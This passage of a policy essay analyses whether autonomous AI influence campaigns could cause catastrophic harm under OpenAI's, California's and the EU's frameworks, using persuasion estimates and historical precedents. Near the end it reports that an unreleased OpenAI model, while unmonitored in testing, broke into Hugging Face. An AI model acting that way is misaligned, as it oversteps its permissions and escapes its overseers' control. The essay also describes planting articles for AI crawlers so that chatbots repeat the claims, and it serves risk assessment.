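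Tadepalli also argues from the election result. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the ads might have helped Republicans a little in a bad year. The response rates are more informative because they show at which stage people stopped engaging with the chatbots.

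The cost of reaching people also limits how much AI saves. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of finding someone to listen, while the arguments cost almost nothing to produce.

An invented example shows how quickly the numbers fall. Suppose a persona network reaches 10 million people and 5% of them engage with it, in the sense that they read enough to follow the argument. Among those 500,000 people, the campaign increases support for its side by 2 percentage points, so 10,000 people change sides. If half of them still hold their new view some months later, the lasting effect is:

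10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 5,000 people

Those 5,000 people are one in every 2,000 reached. They would rarely decide an election if they were spread across a large country, but they could decide a close race if they all lived in one constituency.

The 2 points here are a share of people, whereas most of the experiments report an average movement on a scale. Everyone could move 2 points on a 100-point scale without anyone changing sides. The studies therefore suggest a range for each assumption in the calculation but can't supply exact values. The table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed.

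| Assumption | Original value | Low value | People changed | High value | People changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10 million | 79,400, the Instagram following of the Iranian network that Meta removed | About 40 | 32 million, the potential audience of the Russian accounts on Twitter | 16,000 |
| Share who engage | 5% | 0.9%, the share willing to discuss politics with an AI | About 900 | 60%, the share of the covert group who saw basic income mentioned | 60,000 |
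| Shift among them | 2 points | 1.7 points, the covert effect adjusted for exposure | About 4,200 | 21 points, the effect of one open conversation | 52,500 |
| Share of the shift that lasts | 50% | 14%, after about ten months | 1,400 | 60%, after three weeks | 6,000 |

Doubling any of the four values doubles the result, so the most important assumption is reach, which has the widest plausible range. Its high value is about 400 times its low one, compared with more than 60 times for engagement, about 12 for the size of the shift and 4 for how long it lasts. These comparisons are rough, since a follower count isn't the same as a potential audience, and the 60% comes from people researchers paid to use a chatbot. But the number of people who pay attention is clearly much less certain than how persuasive the message is to those who do.

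The assumptions also depend on each other. To get a 21-point shift, the campaign would need long conversations, which few people want. If 0.9% of 10 million people had such a conversation and 14% of the effect lasted, the campaign would change about 2,700 people. That is fewer than in the original example, even though each conversation is about ten times as persuasive.

Autonomy could therefore matter mainly through reach and engagement, but more posts don't necessarily reach more readers. If an agent doubles the output of a set of accounts but their followers remain the same 79,400 people, those people may just ignore the extra posts.

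### Untested effects of a persona network

The published experiments mostly test one model talking to one person, while a persona network can surround someone with accounts that seem to belong to many independent people. Repetition may matter here because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Influence campaigns have long exploited this effect by posting the same text from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) considers what happens when a model rewords the message each time so that the posts don't look copied.

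Agents could take this further by having the personas agree with each other, or by staging an argument that one side wins. Readers might then conclude that a view is common, even if they don't adopt it. The simulation by Orlando and colleagues included this kind of mutual support, but its audience members were language models. IntelEye's agents reached real people, but its co-founder gave no evidence about what those people thought.

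In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) judges that current models probably don't out-persuade professionals in the real world. But Linch also thinks AI's persuasive abilities are much less well understood than its hacking or mathematical abilities. Linch's definition of persuasion includes capturing attention, building relationships and changing what people think everyone knows, and an experiment with a ten-minute chat can test little of that.

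Social media companies are in the best position to fill the gap, because they can see which users a network reached. After removing the accounts, a company could survey those users and similar users who had not seen the posts. It would face the same difficulty as Eady and colleagues, because people who see a lot of propaganda differ from people who don't. The company could avoid this problem by hiding a known network from a random half of its potential audience for a few weeks and comparing the two halves. But it would have to leave the network running for the other half, making those users subjects in an experiment where propagandists choose the content.

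## Could such an operation cause harm on the scale that frameworks call catastrophic?

An influence operation could cause harm on that scale if it helped to start mass violence or a war, or set off a run on a weak bank. All of these require an imminent crisis, and no known operation run by AI agents has come near causing any of them. The answer also depends on the definition of catastrophe.

### How much harm is enough?

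OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for damage.

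OpenAI took the lower figures from California's law but defines the harm more broadly. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), counts only harm from a short list of conduct, so it excludes a deadly riot set off by false rumours. OpenAI's framework gives the figures as examples of "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", so such a riot could count.

The EU's AI Act sets no numerical threshold for harm. The text published by the European Commission defines a systemic risk as one that can spread widely and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". A campaign that destroyed trust in the courts could qualify even if nobody died.

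However, the risk must also be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If an operator could run the same campaign on an old open-weight model, a developer might argue that its new model adds no systemic risk. That argument is harder for developers that signed the Code of Practice to make because, as CSET explains, they must always assess harmful manipulation.

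### A swung election

To swing an election, an operation has to reach voters in a close contest and change how, or whether, enough of them vote. The European Partnership for Democracy wants the EU to name threats including synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. Such calls wouldn't need to change anyone's opinion. The result would be catastrophic only if the winner then did something very destructive that the loser would not have done.

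Romania is the best precedent for the first part. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. Romanian intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him involving about 25,000 accounts, and the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. Fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so even a small operation could have decided who reached the run-off. But nobody has shown how many votes the accounts won for Georgescu.

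The Brexit referendum shows how much money can depend on a vote. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumes that leaving the EU will reduce productivity by about 4% in the long run, which would cost the economy more than £100 billion a year. Within a few years, the total would exceed OpenAI's harm threshold. But nobody has shown that an influence operation decided the referendum, and many Leave voters wanted things that economic output doesn't measure.

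Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so an operation would have had to switch about 635,000 voters to Remain to change the result. In the earlier invented example, a persona network reached 10 million people and changed the views of 5,000 of them for some months. That is less than a hundredth of the number needed.

The least certain step is whether the posts changed votes. Even if researchers could show that they did, they would still have to compare the winner's decisions with the ones the losing side would have made in office.

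### Incited violence

An operation could incite violence by portraying a group as dangerous, making hostility towards it seem normal, and then spreading a rumour that gives people a reason to attack.

Myanmar is the closest precedent because it involved a covert persona network. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on a military operation that used fake Facebook accounts, some posing as fans of pop stars, to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country, and UN investigators called an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. Those deaths exceed OpenAI's bar, but the army that ran the accounts also led the killing, and might have done so without the online campaign.

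Better evidence of cause and effect comes from Rwanda, where the radio station RTLM called for the killing of Tutsi in 1994. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts caused about 10% of participation in the violence. The station broadcast openly and had powerful backers, so anonymous accounts might have much less effect. Still, the study is evidence that propaganda can add substantially to mass killing already under way.

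To cause catastrophic harm, an influence operation would need people who are armed, organised and ready to act, and this is the condition least likely to be met. Such people are easier to find in a country already at war. Schroeder and colleagues (2026) examine Mali and Ethiopia, and cite research on "hatetags", hashtags that spread dehumanising language during Ethiopia's Tigray conflict.

They also identify obstacles to AI campaigns in such places. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and language models handle many African languages poorly. But those online include journalists, officials and religious leaders, whose posts feed radio talk shows. Poor language tools also make it harder for platforms to find hate speech automatically.

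### A market panic or a bank run

To cause a market panic, a false report has to look credible enough for traders or their software to sell before anyone can check it. For the harm to be catastrophic, the losses would also have to last.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Within about three minutes, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 1% and S&P 500 companies lost about $136 billion in value. The Associated Press and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices regained nearly all their losses within ten minutes of the tweet.

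On paper, the 2013 fall in share prices was 136 times California's $1 billion threshold and more than half of OpenAI's, if that is taken as $200 billion. The S&P 500 is now worth at least three times as much, so the same percentage fall would come to over $400 billion and exceed OpenAI's threshold. But most shareholders lost nothing in 2013. People who sold near the bottom lost money, but their buyers gained roughly the same amount. The size of a brief fall in prices is therefore a poor measure of economic damage.

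The hackers also needed only one message, because they controlled a trusted account. A thousand fake personas would struggle to match a news agency's credibility. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread through several accounts, including one posing as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 fell by only about 0.3% before recovering.

A bank run is more dangerous because if enough depositors believe a false rumour that their bank is failing, their withdrawals can make it fail. In June 2014, after false messages about Bulgarian banks circulated, customers of First Investment Bank withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly $550 million) in one day. The European Commission approved a credit line of 3.3 billion leva for the country's banks, and the run stopped. Another large Bulgarian bank had collapsed the week before, so depositors already had reason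 to worry.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 gives an idea of the possible cost. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and US regulators initially estimated the cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $20 billion. A loss of that size would exceed the $1 billion threshold, but not OpenAI's higher one. However, the bank had real losses, and its depositors panicked without a covert campaign.

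A persona network could help start a bank run, since a depositor may trust many apparent neighbours who say they have moved their money. The bank's failure is the least likely step, because a sound bank can usually borrow enough to pay its depositors, and deposit insurance gives most households little reason to join the run.

### Escalation between states

An operation could push states towards war by inventing a threat or insult that leaders believe, or that the public believes so strongly that leaders feel they have to respond. For this to lead to war, a government would have to act before it discovered the deception, and its rival would have to respond in kind.

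In May 2017, hackers posted false quotations from Qatar's emir on its state news agency's website. Less than two weeks later, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar, and the dispute lasted until January 2021. The rating agency Moody's estimated that Qatar used $38.5 billion to support its economy in the first two months. Not all of that money was lost, but the figure gives an idea of the scale of the harm.

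Qatar had denied the quotations almost immediately, and its neighbours had resented its policies for years, so they may have used the story as an excuse. But leaders do sometimes believe false reports. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister read an invented story about an Israeli nuclear threat and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was also a nuclear power, though nothing further happened.

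A war would easily exceed every framework's threshold for catastrophic harm. The least likely step between an influence operation and a war is a government's decision to attack, because governments can check a story through diplomats, intelligence agencies and direct contact with their rivals before they send troops. AI agents might make checking harder by supplying many accounts that appear to confirm the same event, but no precedent shows that this would be enough to make a government attack.

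### Slow loss of trust

Schroeder and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about a gradual process. Agents join many separate communities and post as if they had reached the same opinion independently. People who rely on their peers' opinions then mistake this invented consensus for real agreement. The agents spread doubts about electoral commissions, courts or statistics bureaus in the same way, until "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election, become acceptable. Schroeder and colleagues present these claims as conditional on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

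The best precedent for deaths from an influence operation concerns vaccines. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used at least 300 fake X accounts posing as Filipinos to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines during the Covid-19 pandemic. No one has measured how many people refused a vaccine because of the accounts.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large such a campaign would have to be. Suppose that vaccination reduces a person's risk of dying in an epidemic by one in 1,000. If an operation persuades 5,000 people to refuse vaccination, about 5 of them die as a result. It would take more than 50,000 refusals to cause more than 50 deaths, and about 2 million to cause 2,000. If every 10 million people reached produced 5,000 lasting changes of mind, as in the earlier example, the operation would have to reach about 100 million people to meet the lower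 threshold and 4 billion to meet the higher one.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that fake accounts cause the loss of trust. People also lose trust because of real scandals, bad government and hostile politicians. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that trust was already falling and that domestic political elites are now major sources of disinformation. Some readers may also respond to a flood of fake posts by relying more on professional news, which would limit the harm.

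### How the answer changes with the bar

The table assumes that the operation achieves its aim, which is the least certain part of every route.

| Route | Severe harm in the Preparedness Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Systemic risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swung election | Only through the winner's later decisions | Unlikely, because the harm builds up over years | Yes |
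| Incited violence | Yes, where armed groups are ready to act | Yes | Yes |
| Market panic | Only if prices stay low | Possibly, if paper losses count | Yes, if it affects the EU |
| Bank run | Only if it spreads to many banks | Yes, if the bank is large and weak | Yes, if it affects the EU |
| Escalation between states | Yes, if it leads to war | Yes, if it leads to war | Yes, if it affects the EU |
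| Slow loss of trust | Only indirectly, such as through refused vaccines | Unlikely, because there is no single incident | Yes |

The thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion are much lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but they apply only to single incidents, which excludes some harms that OpenAI's could include. The Preparedness Framework doesn't say that severe harm must come from one event, so 3,000 deaths over two years of refused vaccinations could in principle count. Of the three definitions, only the EU's treats damage to democracy as a harm in itself.

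### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that more false content would probably have little effect, because demand limits how much misinformation people consume and the existing supply already meets that demand. Most people see little misinformation, and those who look for it tend to agree with it already. The Russian posts on Twitter in 2016, for example, mainly reached people who already favoured Trump.

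Schroeder and colleagues (2025) accept that the Russian campaign had no detectable effect on opinions, but they think this shows the limits of human staff, which agents could overcome. They also emphasise the social pressure of an apparent majority, which could affect people who never looked for false stories. This answers the argument about demand only if agents can get into communities that the Russian accounts failed to reach, which would take more than cheaper labour.

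The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that additional misinformation competes for the same limited attention. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. For each of the others, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. This is good evidence that AI has not made individual fakes much more dangerous. It is weaker evidence about agents, because without AI a few hundred dollars might buy one doctored video but not a month of conversations by a thousand personas.

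Schroeder and colleagues describe two tactics that need little public attention. Agents could harass a journalist or an election official until that person leaves public life, and only the target has to read the posts. Operators can also publish articles for AI developers' web crawlers to collect, in the hope that chatbots will repeat the claims. The pro-Russian "Pravda" network appears to do this by posting copies of articles on hundreds of sites that few people visit. Both tactics weaken the argument about attention, although it isn't obvious how either could cause thousands of deaths.

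Simon and Altay also argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that AI did not disrupt the 2024 elections as many people had predicted, and that new media often provoke exaggerated fears. Meta said at the time that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024. But by August 2026, every influence network in Meta's threat report used generative AI. Adoption came later than predicted, and the predicted effects on voters still lack evidence.

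Mowshowitz is not much reassured by the lack of harm so far. He believes OpenAI left persuasion out because it saw the problem as "mundane and reversible", and he expects that with later models it will be neither. The later experiments in which AI beat elite debaters give his view some support, although most of the effect faded. His argument is a good reason to keep testing new models, but it is not evidence that current ones can cause a catastrophe.

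### Plausible and severe

Autonomous campaigns meet OpenAI's requirement for a plausible causal path. Myanmar provides one, and nothing in it depends on people having typed the posts.

Mowshowitz objects to the requirement itself. He thinks a developer is bound to fail if it defends only against dangers it can describe in detail, especially when models act autonomously. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 partly supports him. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wasn't monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do. However, OpenAI hadn't overlooked this type of harm, since it already tracked hacking as a danger.

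Whether autonomous campaigns meet the severity criterion is arguable. OpenAI requires "a plausible threat model" that would create severe harm, which is less demanding than showing the harm is likely. Incited violence and war meet that standard on a literal reading. A swung election is a much weaker case because the harm depends on what a government does later. OpenAI could reply that in the violent cases, the armed group is the main cause and the campaign only contributes.

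That reply would be easier to accept if OpenAI applied it to every capability. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon doesn't release the weapon either. But the AI may add more in that case, because the weapon may be impossible to make without expert help, while an army can attack a minority without any fake accounts. The next criterion covers how much the AI adds.

### Is the harm new?

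An autonomous campaign run by a state probably fails the "net new" criterion, because governments could already run similar operations in 2021. The Internet Research Agency's wider project had a budget of about $15 million a year, which most governments could afford. Myanmar's army had as many as 700 people working on its operation.

The criterion also covers outcomes that are new for a particular kind of attacker, so a campaign by a small group or one person is more likely to meet it. The operator in rural Bangladesh used an automated program to produce hundreds of false stories, work that would once have required a staff. OpenAI already counts this kind of change in biology, where a model can reach High by enabling novices to create threats that experts already know how to make. The same reasoning would apply if a three-member militia could run a campaign that used to need an army.

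But the savings may be smaller than the price of AI-written text suggests, because cheap content doesn't establish what a complete campaign would cost, as Schroeder and colleagues (2026) note. Using Zhongren Chen and colleagues' estimates of the cost per voter, persuading 635,000 people would cost about $30 million to $48 million with a chatbot, compared with $64 million by traditional methods. Both amounts are affordable for a rich state but too high for a lone activist.

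Those figures are for open persuasion, and a covert network might find its audience more cheaply. Judging whether autonomous campaigns are net new therefore requires evidence about the full cost of an effective campaign, which doesn't yet exist.

### Must the harm be fast or permanent?

Deaths from riots or war clearly meet OpenAI's last criterion, that the harm be immediate or beyond repair. A fall in share prices is immediate, but it does not meet the severity criterion if prices recover within minutes. Romania could rerun its election because the court acted before anyone took office. A fraud discovered two years into a presidency would be much harder to undo.

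Slow loss of trust is the difficult case. OpenAI's criterion excludes slow harms only if people could repair them. That rule is sensible if someone notices the harm early enough to repair it.

The rule is harder to justify when the harm is slow because it is hidden. Articles by Iran's invented journalists had appeared for fifteen months before OpenAI exposed the operation. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model. And if a campaign helped to bring in emergency rule, the officials with the power to reverse it might be the ones who benefited. OpenAI could keep the criterion but count a remedy as feasible only if someone is likely to detect the harm while the remedy still works. Some autonomous campaigns would then meet the criterion, though their harm would still have to be severe.
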